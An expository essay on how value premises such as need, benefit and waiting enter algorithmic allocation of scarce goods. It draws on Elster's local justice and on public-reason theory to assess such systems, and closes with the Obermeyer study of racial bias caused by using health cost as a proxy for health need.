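# Which value premises may an AI system use when it allocates scarce goods?

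## How value premises enter an allocation system

Hospitals, housing agencies and schools often have fewer organs, flats or places than people who could use them, so someone has to decide who goes without. Doctors, caseworkers and committees have long done this by judgement, points or a queue. Many public bodies now leave part of the work to software that scores each applicant from recorded data, and staff serve applicants in order of score. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes North American homelessness services that rank clients by predicted vulnerability, and public schools that use similar tools to find pupils at risk of dropping out.

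A ranking of patients for transplant depends on both factual and value premises. A factual premise is about how things are or will be, for instance that a patient will probably die within a year without a transplant. A value premise is about what matters or who has the stronger claim, for instance that the sickest patient should go first, or the one who has waited longest. Better data can correct only factual premises, because a doctor who knew every patient's future exactly would still have to choose between saving the sickest and saving the most years of life.

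A contested resource is a good that is too scarce to go to everyone who claims it and whose fair division people dispute. A kidney is the standard example, because it cannot be split, and giving it to one patient denies it to the others. Scarcity is sometimes a choice. *From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022) distinguishes natural scarcity, such as that of Picasso's paintings, from artificial scarcity, where an institution could supply more of one good by supplying less of another. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) treats the number of people a programme can serve as one of the planner's design decisions, and considers such decisions at least as important as the rule that picks recipients. A city has already acted on a value premise if it pays for a better ranking of homeless applicants when it could have paid for more flats.

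### Principles older than the software

The political theorist Jon Elster uses "local justice" to mean the way particular institutions, such as draft boards and transplant teams, hand out scarce goods and unavoidable burdens. Theories of global justice, by contrast, concern the basic structure of a whole society. Elster's *Local Justice* (1992) examines college admissions, transplants, layoffs and conscription. In a review of the book, the economist Alvin Roth (1993) remarked that this material yields no concise set of organising principles, which Elster readily admitted. Still, a handful of principles recur.

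A simple lottery gives every applicant the same chance. In *Taming Chance*, Elster (1987) gives several reasons for using one, though it can look like an abdication of responsibility. Fine comparisons between applicants cost money, patients may die while they are being compared, and the tests that institutions rely on often predict badly. Elster therefore sees merit in drawing lots among everyone above a minimum standard. Lotteries can also give applicants unequal chances. West German medical schools once set each applicant's chance of admission in proportion to a points score.

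A queue rewards waiting, so it favors whoever joins early. Roth says that American doctors put fetuses on the transplant list so that they would build up waiting time, until the rules changed.

Elster points out that "need", which seems the obvious principle for allocating medicine or housing, has two meanings. The neediest person may be the one with the lowest level of welfare or the one who would benefit most from the good. These can be different people, because a severe disability may leave someone very badly off and also limit how much any treatment can help.

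Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, carries this over to AI. Das supposes that a single number, *w*, measures each person's welfare, and distinguishes three rules:

- Give to those with the lowest *w* beforehand. Most of the US homelessness system works roughly this way.
- Give to those who will have the highest *w* afterwards, as a selective school does when it admits pupils who would have done well anywhere.
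- Give to those whose *w* will rise the most. Battlefield triage does this, and passes over both the lightly wounded and the hopeless.

Das argues that none of these is best everywhere. Transplant programmes often put sicker patients first, even where treating healthier patients earlier would produce better results overall, partly because people do not want to live in a society that might abandon them.

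Allocation by desert depends on what a person has done. At the end of the Second World War, the American army released soldiers by a points score that gave heavy weight to length and danger of service, along with family dependents. Elster gives a counter-example from the same war, in which doctors gave scarce penicillin to soldiers with venereal disease, who could soon fight again, ahead of men with combat wounds.

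### Three applicants and one place

Most real systems mix such principles, so they need weights, which are numbers that set how much each consideration counts relative to the others in a score. In an invented case, A, B and C compete for one place and are scored from 0 to 1. A scores 0.9 for need, 0.3 for benefit and 0.4 for waiting. B scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and C scores 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0. If need has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, A's total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.68, which is the highest, and A gets the place.

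| Weights for need, benefit, waiting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | **0.68** | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.44 | **0.68** | 0.58 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.40 | **0.78** |
| One third each | 0.53 | 0.53 | **0.63** |

With the same data, any of the applicants can come first, depending on the weights. Equal weights are also a choice rather than a neutral default, and here they favour C. The scales involve choices too. Someone decided how many months of waiting score 1.0, and a higher number would shrink C's lead.

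A mistaken factual premise can also change who gets the place. Suppose the agency favours benefit, as in the second row, and B's predicted benefit of 0.9 is too high. If the true figure is below about 0.73, C should have had the place. Medical evidence could be used to contest that prediction, but contesting the weight of 0.6 would require an argument about values.

### Predicting an outcome and deciding who gets the good

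The example assumes that need and benefit are known. In practice, an agency can seldom observe them in time, so it uses a learned system, whose scoring rule a computer has fitted to past cases. *From fair predictions to just decisions* divides the process into two steps. The prediction step estimates an unknown quantity, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. The decision step turns the estimates into an allocation, for instance by serving the top ten. The paper assigns fairness to the first step and justice to the second, so a bank could have a just rule (lend to the applicants most likely to repay) but apply it unfairly because its model underestimates women's chances of repaying. The division is useful, but the two steps separate cleanly only after someone has decided what to predict.

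*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of targeting criterion matters. Write Y(0) for a person's outcome without help and Y(1) for the outcome with it. An agency can target people by baseline risk, which depends on Y(0) alone, or by the expected effect of helping, which is the difference between Y(1) and Y(0). These criteria correspond to Elster's two meanings of need. A perfect forecaster could supply both figures, but the agency would still have to choose between them.

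US guidance on supervised release, which lets defendants out before trial under conditions such as monitoring or counselling, contains competing aims. Some of it recommends the least restrictive conditions that reasonably assure court appearance and public safety, and choosing those requires knowing what effect the conditions have. Other guidance directs limited resources to the people "assessed as the least likely to succeed". Liu and colleagues accept that targeting by risk can be right, but want such aims to be stated openly and debated. But an agency can observe each person's outcome only with the conditions or only without them, so it must estimate effects from trials or from strong assumptions. Risk is usually easier to estimate, and an agency can end up targeting by risk for that reason, without anyone having discussed whether it should.

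### Where the premises sit

Someone must decide who is eligible before a model makes any predictions. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) lists the "prediction universe", the set of people a model covers, among the main decisions in framing a problem. Elster's *Local Justice* describes adoption agencies that screened out people over forty, single parents, working wives and low-income families, and applied the same criteria when placing children whom few families came forward to adopt. People outside the pool have no score, so a later audit of the scores will not include them.

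The target variable is the quantity that engineers train a model to predict, often as a stand-in for something they care about but cannot measure. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff and settles for predicted sales figures. Even loan default must be defined, since a lender has to decide how many missed months count. US care programmes used health cost as a stand-in for health need. Ordinary accuracy tests will not expose a bad choice of target, because they check only how well the model predicts the stand-in. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that a model can pass such tests even if it predicts the intended quantity badly.

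*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) examines how the choice of target, the outcome a model predicts, affects who gets a place in a programme with a fixed number of places. It takes all the models that are almost as accurate as the best one and counts the people who would gain or lose a place if the agency switched between them. It then repeats the count while also varying the target among several defensible options. On a healthcare dataset, the choice of target could move considerably more people in or out of the programme than the choice among near-equal models of one target. An agency that focuses on small gains in accuracy may therefore be working on the smaller problem.

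Input features are the facts about a person that the model may use. Whether a history of heavy drinking helps predict how a new liver will fare is a factual question, and it might. Whether that history should count against a patient is a value question, and some people want it to count as a judgement on conduct or as a deterrent. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) discusses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of possible child maltreatment in a Pennsylvania county, and cites research that treats the design decisions of the tool's developers as policy choices outside democratic oversight.

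The value weights in an allocation system can be implicit. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) infers from an allocation the preferences that would produce it, using the Mexican cash-transfer programme PROGRESA as a test case. It then works out how other preferences would change the allocation. Under one alternative set, indigenous households would lose priority and poor households would gain it, while a policy that valued only health effects would slightly raise the priority of indigenous households.

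The relative weight given to each kind of error determines how high a predicted probability must be before anyone acts. Suppose that missing a person who needed help is four times as bad as giving a place to someone who did not. Then help is worth offering whenever the predicted probability of need exceeds 1/(1+4), or 0.2. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Clinical panels make choices of this kind. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) cites colorectal cancer screening recommendations that imply a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75.

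Often, though, the budget sets the cut-off, however serious the errors are. Moon and Guha compare two ways of allocating a limited budget. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category, then the next, until the money runs out in what they call the cut-off category, whose members have equal chances at the remainder. Under weighted shares, each category receives a fixed fraction of the places. With 100 places for 80 people in high need, 40 in moderate need and 60 in low need, strict ranking gives them chances of 1, 0.5 and 0. Shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent give about 0.63, 0.75 and 0.33, so the moderate group does better than the neediest because it is small. If the budget falls to 40 places, the chances under strict ranking become 0.5, 0 and 0, while under weighted shares all three fall in the same proportion. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking, the ratio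 between two social groups' chances can grow without limit as resources shrink, even if nobody discriminates within a category.

Finally, managers can add constraints after the scores exist, such as a quota, a reserved share or a maximum waiting time. In the example above, a guaranteed maximum wait would give C the place whatever the weights. Das mentions work on housing for homeless young people in which policymakers specify fairness constraints and an algorithm looks for the most efficient allocation within them. An advantage of this approach is that it makes one value premise explicit, though the others remain inside the score.

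### Disagreement that evidence does not end

Some disputes about these premises come from ignorance or self-interest. Disagreement is reasonable when it persists among informed people who reason well and in good faith. Elster treats it as uncontroversial that a patient who will die of cancer within a week has a weaker claim to a kidney than a young and otherwise healthy one. More general principles are still contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* sets out rival families of principles based on equality, welfare, desert and liberty, among others, and philosophers have not converged on any of them.

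A puzzle by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which Elster discusses, isolates the problem by stipulating all the facts. Three people are in a boat that can carry two, and the captain must stay to navigate. If an old man with a broken shoulder goes overboard, the other two have an 80 per cent chance of survival; if a strong young man goes, the chance is 50 per cent. Anyone who wants the most survivors will sacrifice the old man. Kohlberg would have the old man and the young man draw straws. Elster finds Kohlberg's reasoning confused, and calculates that maximising the worst-off man's prospects would require a weighted lottery that gives the old man eight chances in thirteen of staying. Elster's own view of distributive justice is that total welfare should be maximised, subject to a minimum for each person, and he concedes that he cannot fully justify it.

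More measurements of the boat would not help. An agency that picks one of these answers and builds it into a score imposes it on people who have sound reasons to prefer another. According to theories of public reason, which start from this kind of disagreement, power is legitimate only if everyone bound by it could reasonably accept its justification.

### Why the premises are hard to see

People can object to a value premise only if they can find it. A system is opaque when people cannot inspect its premises, and this opacity has three sources.

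Secrecy is the simplest problem. If a vendor treats the weights in the three-person example as a trade secret, A learns only that B came first. Publishing the weights fully solves this, because A can then redo the sum.

Publishing a system's details helps much less when the system is complex. A large learned model may contain millions of numbers, none of which stands for "need" or "waiting", and even its engineers may be unable to say which considerations it trades off against each other.

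The remaining reason a value premise can go unnoticed is that the people affected lack expertise. A patient who does not know how clinicians estimate benefit may not understand even a short, public formula. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they extended life, without considering quality of life. Patients who would give up some months of life for better ones had no reason to suspect that the ranking ignored this preference, unless a doctor who understood the system explained it.

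Disclosing a system's rules also may not reveal the reasons for them. An official website publishes the table that converts scores on the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial tool, into recommendations, but Liu and colleagues could not tell how the thresholds were chosen. Passi and Barocas spent six months observing a corporate data science team and found that it negotiated the definition of its problem during the work, seldom with explicit moral considerations in mind. When that happens, the system contains a value premise with no record of the reason for it.

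## A proposal to test algorithms by public reason

An applicant who learns which premise kept them from getting a place still needs a standard for judging it. The agency has one, but the applicant may reject it in good faith. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, took a standard from political philosophy, under which whoever runs the system must be able to defend it on grounds that every reasonable person could accept. Philosophers developed this idea for constitutions and religious disputes rather than for scores, and the main argument about Binns's proposal is whether it can be applied at the level of detail that a score requires.

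### Between consent and truth

Laws bind people who disagree with them. This might be justified by consent (people agreed to the law) or by truth (the law is correct). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places public reason between the two. On this view, the justification for a rule depends on whether people could reasonably accept the grounds for it, not on whether they have accepted it. Being correct is not enough. In an example Binns borrows from David Estlund, it would be wrong to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine even if the Pope really knew God's will.

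John Rawls, the American philosopher who developed the most influential account of public reason, attributed lasting disagreement to what he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence is complex and conflicting, and people who agree on which considerations matter can still weigh them differently. Concepts are vague in borderline cases, and people's life experience shapes how they read evidence and rank values. Questions often have strong considerations on both sides, and no institution has room for every value. Most of these burdens apply to allocating a flat or a kidney. Two caseworkers may share every fact about two applicants, agree that need and waiting time both matter, and still rank the applicants differently without either having made a mistake.

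For Rawls, reasonable people accept these burdens and are ready to propose fair terms and keep to them if others will. A landlord who wants to exclude tenants of a particular race may be clever and consistent, but he is not reasonable in this sense, so he gets no veto over a rule against discrimination. Rawls therefore holds, in his principle of legitimacy, that officials have legitimate power only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject.

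Arguments about those essentials may appeal to political values, such as equal basic liberties, equality of opportunity and a just distribution of income, and to plain facts and uncontroversial science. They cannot depend on a religion, or on a complete secular philosophy such as utilitarianism. So an agency that favours the applicants with most to gain may argue that allocating a scarce flat should do some good, but not that maximising total welfare is the whole of morality. Rawls's *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) allows for a family of liberal conceptions of justice rather than a single theory, and citizens can go on debating them.

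Rawls applied the requirement only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. He thought citizens could vote on ordinary legislation according to their wider convictions. Critics doubt that anyone can separate the two, because almost everything a government does affects who gets what. The philosopher Jonathan Quong extends the requirement to coercive laws in general, and others extend it to private coercion too.

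### The same reasons, or different reasons for the same rule

Theorists also disagree about whether everyone must accept a rule for the same reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* starts from a formula that leaves this open: a coercive law is justified if and only if every member of the public has a sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason is sufficient if it has some support and nothing defeats it.

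On the strictest consensus view, every *Rᵢ* must be the same, but Rawls and Quong allow people to support a rule for different reasons, as long as everyone could recognise each reason as relevant. Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, considers Quong's account perhaps the most comprehensive defence of the consensus model, which admits only public reasons and has people assess them by shared standards.

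Gerald Gaus defended the rival convergence view. Suppose a city gives need the largest weight in its housing score. One resident approves because scripture commands care for the poorest, and another because people need a home to have equal opportunity. Gaus would count both reasons. A reason only has to be intelligible, meaning that others can see why it is a reason by the standards of the person who holds it.

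Quong objects that convergence makes sense only if a reason can be valid for one person and not for another, which is a disputed philosophical claim. Another problem is that private reasons can defeat a rule as well as support it, so few rules might survive in a large and varied public. Gaus replies that people compare a rule with having no rule at all, and most would rather live under one they think second best than have none. Several rules will usually pass this test, and Gaus expected social evolution to select one.

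### How Binns applies it to algorithms

Under Binns's narrow definition of accountability, one party owes another a justification for its conduct and may face a sanction if the other finds the justification inadequate. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application because of an automated score, and the customer asks why. The bank might cite the past success of its methods, the rigour of its psychometric test or, Binns adds, divine providence. People who call for accountability seldom specify which of these answers should satisfy the customer.

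In Binns's view, every algorithmic decision embeds epistemic and normative assumptions, so the bank cannot defend a decision just by saying that it followed the data. Epistemic assumptions include factual premises and standards of evidence, such as whether a correlation is good enough to act on. Normative assumptions are value premises, for instance that it is fair to treat one person according to how similar people have behaved. The bank makes both kinds of assumption even if it has never discussed them.

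If a dispute is settled by the bank's standards, accountability becomes a formality because the bank is approving its own conduct. Using the customer's standards instead would let anyone with unusual views block even an accurate and carefully designed system. Binns rejects both outcomes because each holds one party to standards it could not reasonably accept. Binns concludes that the bank must be able to account for its system in epistemic and normative terms that all reasonable people could accept.

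This conclusion is less secure than the steps before it. The failure of two extremes does not prove that a shared standard exists between them, and Binns leaves the content of that standard to debate among equal citizens. Binns also declines to choose among the versions of public reason, though the phrase "shared common principles" in the paper fits consensus better than convergence. Agencies can also apply consensus more easily, because an official who writes a justification for thousands of strangers cannot know their private reasons.

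When people do share a principle, the test can settle a case. Suppose some landlords have long refused tenants on religious grounds, and a rental agency trains a scoring system on their decisions. The system may reproduce the pattern even if nobody at the agency intended it. The agency cannot justify the resulting scores to the applicants they disadvantage, just as the landlords could not have justified their refusals to the people they turned away.

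Binns then considers a tenant whom landlords used to favour because of their religion. Engineers remove the bias from the data, and the tenant now finds it harder to get a home. The loss is real, but others need not accept the tenant's complaint, because religious membership is not a public reason for preference in housing. The test thus constrains the people subject to a system as well as those who run it. But if the engineers had also deleted the record of the tenant's five years on the waiting list, the tenant could object on grounds that any other applicant would recognise.

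Binns is more tentative about factual premises. In an example from a European Union court case on insurance, women are on average more responsible drivers, but being a woman is not the "real cause" of responsible driving. The cause may be a psychological disposition that is more common among women. People who think that only causes justify different treatment will object to a premium based on sex, however well sex predicts accidents. Binns suggests asking whether the causal link is among what Rawls called "plain truths", which are widely accepted by citizens or available to them.

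Applied strictly, that would rule out most learned systems, which find correlations and seldom establish causes. On a milder reading, people need to accept the method of testing a prediction, even if they have never heard of the result. An agency could then use a new predictor of benefit after testing it on fresh cases in a way that outsiders could follow. Binns does not choose between these readings.

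Binns answers two objections. The first is that democratic laws against discrimination already bring public reason to bear on algorithms. Binns replies that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, and that having to give an account forces an organisation to state its goals and the limits on pursuing them. The second is that some models are too complex for anyone to explain. Binns replies that many systems in use are simpler, and that if an operator can say only that a neural network produced the result, people may decide that the justification fails by default. Binns adds that the goal of a system can matter more than its workings, so a justification might sometimes be acceptable without a full explanation.

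### The objection that public reasons run out

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think that debates about algorithmic fairness often skip the earlier question of who may hold a power. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate this question from how the holder uses the power and for what ends. Being able to manage a friend's money better than the friend does would not entitle someone to take over. Similarly, a housing score's fairness and accuracy do not show that its vendor had any right to design it. Public approval does not show this either, because it may rest on mistaken beliefs.

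The proposal concerns new power, such as the influence over pretrial detention that the American company Northpointe gained through its risk tool COMPAS. It does not require new authority for every piece of software, and an insurer that already sets premiums lawfully may not need any. Consent could in principle make new power legitimate, but people often do not know that a system is scoring them, and a defendant cannot choose a court that does not use one.

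Stone and Mittelstadt argue that public reason cannot fill this gap either, because it is incomplete on questions of detail. Rawls confined it to fundamentals partly because agreement is easier to reach on them. The designers of a scoring system have to decide how much bias is tolerable, what spread of outcomes is equitable and how to monitor the results. If the system predicts reoffending, they must weigh jailing people who would not have reoffended against releasing people who will. The right balance depends on contested claims about what prison does to employment, mental health and families, and the costs to the community. Reasonable people will disagree about these claims, so designers will have to rely on private reasons.

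Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions. One is for groups, such as members of a profession, who may share enough beliefs to settle detailed questions among themselves. This exception seldom helps with scarce goods, because even if surgeons agree about how to measure survival, the allocation rule binds patients, who have no such training in common.

The other exception covers systems that belong to the basic structure of society, Rawls's term for the major institutions that assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI now shapes this structure, since public bodies and banks use it to decide who gets welfare, public housing, bail or a loan. These systems deeply affect people's life chances, and they can compound inequality because they affect how past choices turn into later opportunities.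 Gabriel concludes that operators owe the public a rationale that goes beyond their own private goals, and that developers should test the systems before use and explain their performance in nontechnical terms.

If Gabriel is right, many systems that allocate contested resources fall under the exception, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that public reasons will be sufficiently complete in those cases. They concede too much, because the importance of a good does not make it easier to agree on how to allocate it. A homelessness score may determine who sleeps indoors, which makes it a matter of basic justice, but its designers still have to choose how much weight to give waiting time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public reason lists health care among the topics where it is unclear whether public reason can supply answers.

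The same entry distinguishes two ways public reason can be incomplete. It is indeterminate on a question if it provides no answer, and inconclusive if it supports several answers but cannot rank them. Most defenders accept that public reason is often inconclusive but deny that this is a defect. They hold that its purpose is to ensure that whatever rule a society adopts can be justified to everyone, and that people may choose among the acceptable rules by any method that is itself justifiable.

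Stone and Mittelstadt's reoffending example looks inconclusive rather than indeterminate. Someone who wants to release more defendants appeals to liberty, and someone who wants to release fewer appeals to safety. Each accepts that the other's value matters, but they disagree about its weight, as we would expect from Rawls's burdens of judgment. So the objection succeeds against anyone who hopes to settle the threshold by public reason. Binns needs only the weaker claim that whoever picks the threshold must be able to defend it in public terms.

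### Authorisation by equal influence

Someone still has to choose, and Stone and Mittelstadt favour democratic authorisation. They accept that any shared rule limits freedom, but they object to arrangements in which some people make the rules for others. If all citizens have equal influence over a decision, no one has a higher status than anyone else, even if they never agree.

One difficulty is that millions of people cannot vote on every system, and elected representatives have more influence than the people who elect them. Stone and Mittelstadt answer, following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, that voters should choose representatives based on clear policies, hold them to those policies once elected, and be able to contest their decisions. Many states already have legislatures and regulators that come close to this, so no new institution is needed.

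Critics also doubt that the public or its representatives understand the technology well enough. Stone and Mittelstadt respond that neither needs a detailed understanding of it. A legislature authorises companies to sell insurance, sets capital requirements and forbids discrimination, but does not calculate anyone's premium. It could likewise set general guidelines for automated systems and leave technical decisions to experts.

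Another objection is that wealth and education give some citizens far more influence than others. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees. An imperfect procedure can still confer some legitimacy, though some procedures are too unequal to confer any.

The comparison with insurance is the weakest of these replies for scarce goods. In the earlier example of A, B and C, a legislature might fix the weight of need at 0.45 and let engineers divide the rest between benefit and waiting. If the engineers assign 0.30 to benefit and 0.25 to waiting, A gets the place. If they assign 0.40 and 0.15, B gets it, and if they assign 0.15 and 0.40, C does. A legislature that treats this split as technical lets the engineers choose the decisive value premise. Elected bodies, or regulators who answer to them, would have to approve all the weights and probably the target variable as well, leaving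 experts to estimate the facts.

Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that equal influence does not guarantee a decent result either. A religious majority could vote itself extra points for housing. But Stone and Mittelstadt still want public reasons to justify constitutional essentials, which would presumably include a rule against religious preference. Their position is therefore closer to Binns's than the criticism suggests. People can vote among the options that public reason allows.

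Later work often requires more than one kind of justification. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) treats substantive justification, procedural legitimacy and proper authority as separate demands, and expresses doubt that the most powerful AI systems could meet even a basic requirement of publicity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades arrangements for governing AI. An arrangement gets the top grade for legitimacy only if a deliberative legislature has authorised it and officials offer justifications that reasonable people with different worldviews could accept. It gets a lower grade if its decision criteria are proprietary.

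*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is more practical. Where nobody can explain individual decisions, it recommends publishing stable principles for the whole system, sending short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and giving people a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. These measures resemble accountability for reasonableness, the conditions that Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed for rationing health care. C can learn from a letter that waiting counted for 0.2, but C also needs somewhere to argue that it should have counted for more.

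### Which weightings survive

Suppose the agency that ranks A, B and C adds 0.15 to B's total because B belongs to its founder's church. With equal weights, B rises from 0.53 to 0.68 and overtakes C, who has 0.63. The test excludes this bonus, and B could not complain if the agency later removed it.

The test can also rule out a reason for a weight without ruling out the weight itself. An agency might give benefit a weight of 0.6 because successful clients impress its donors. Gabriel's requirement of a public rationale excludes that reason, but the agency could defend the same weight by arguing that a scarce place should go where it helps most. A negative weight on need has no such defence, since it would favour better-off applicants simply because they are better off.

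Weights of zero are harder to judge. A rule that ignored benefit could give a kidney to Elster's dying cancer patient, which almost nobody would accept. But none of the three applicants is in that position. A pure queue would give the place to C on a principle that A and B can recognise, even if they think it too crude.

Suppose, generously, that public reason forbids crude rules and requires each consideration to count for at least a quarter of the total. Of the four weightings in the original example, only the equal one remains, but that still does not settle who gets the place.

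| Weights for need, benefit, waiting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | **0.625** | 0.525 | 0.575 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.475 | **0.625** | 0.600 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.450 | **0.725** |

Convergence does not narrow the choice much. If the alternative is to have no rule and leave the place empty, each applicant has some reason to accept any of these weightings. If the alternative is an equal lottery, and applicants may judge by self-interest, the two who would lose under a given weighting will prefer the lottery, so no weighting will pass. Theorists avoid this by imagining people who are better informed or more impartial than real ones. Rawls's "veil of ignorance", for example, hides from people which position they will occupy. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz doubted that this kind of idealisation leaves any real role for consent. A, who lost the place, may not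 be persuaded by the claim that an impartial version of A would have agreed to the weights.

The test can do more with factual premises. B's win under the original benefit-heavy weighting depends on a prediction of how much B would benefit. If the prediction rests on B's postcode and nobody has checked it on new applicants, A and C can reject it by standards of evidence that B also accepts. The agency would then have to produce a better estimate or stop relying on this one.

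The agency needs to choose the weights by a method that all three applicants could accept. It might ask an elected council to vote, or it might draw lots, which some defenders of public reason prefer to private doctrine when shared reasons give no answer. A lottery among the applicants gives each one chance in three, but a lottery among the four weightings in the original example gives C one chance in two, and A and B one in four each, because C wins under two of the four.

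## Health cost used in place of health need in US care programmes

Researchers have traced the effects of one badly chosen target variable in detail at an American hospital.

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex illnesses. Patients in these programmes get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. This care is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, software of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

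Vendors seldom give outsiders enough access to examine such products. These researchers had the software's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records, so they could determine whether the scores were wrong and why.

### From benefit to need to cost

The software predicted a patient's total medical spending for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The predicted spending was the patient's risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information and considered whether the programme would help.

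This ranking relies on two substitutions. The hospital wanted to know which patients would benefit from the programme. Health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, which let them predict need instead of estimating the programme's effect. Developers then used cost as a proxy for need.

Cost had several advantages as a measure of health need. Insurers already record it, and sicker patients on average need and receive more care. The programme was partly meant to save money, so patients with high future costs looked like good candidates. Using cost was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

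### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They tested whether the score was calibrated across race, meaning that patients with the same score have the same outcome on average, whatever their race. If R is the score and Y is the outcome, the condition is

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

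The result depends on what Y is, and with cost as Y, the condition roughly held. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who checked the software only against its own target, cost, would have passed it.

The condition failed when Y was health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a gap of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

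Care for Black patients in the sample cost more on average than care for White patients, because the Black patients were sicker. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Lack of insurance cannot explain the difference, because all the patients were insured. The study cites wider research on transport, inflexible jobs, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

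To see how this gap affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated a ranking without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A hospital that corrected its software should expect a smaller change, because the simulation sorted patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance. For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, that differed only in their target variable. The table shows the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

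| Target variable | Share of all costs captured | Share of avoidable costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own target best, but none predicted the others badly. The racial make-up of the group varied much more than the models' accuracy did. Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, and the main drawback was a less accurate prediction of spending.

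### What the developer and the regulators did

Before publishing, Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. By one measure, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the software's inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers continued to work with the company, unpaid, on a better measure of health for a future version.

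UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the software, was more defensive in public. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but the criticism was that it used cost in place of need. The company added that the score was only one input and that a doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most.

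The study tested how much doctors corrected the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9 per cent. The doctors' review therefore did little to offset the effect of using cost as the target. This does not mean that they chose carelessly, because they also had to consider administrative rules, as well as facts missing from the data.

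Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, objected that the study covered one medical centre and asked whether the tool or the hospital's use of it was at fault. The manufacturer replicated the finding nationally, which largely answers her objection. As for her question, hospitals could have combined the tool's score with other information, as she recommended, but they bought the tool to identify patients with complex health needs.

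New York's financial services and health departments opened an investigation in 2019. In a letter to UnitedHealth, they called the results of its Impact Pro algorithm unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The company could either stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reported a possible fine of up to $1,000 per violation.

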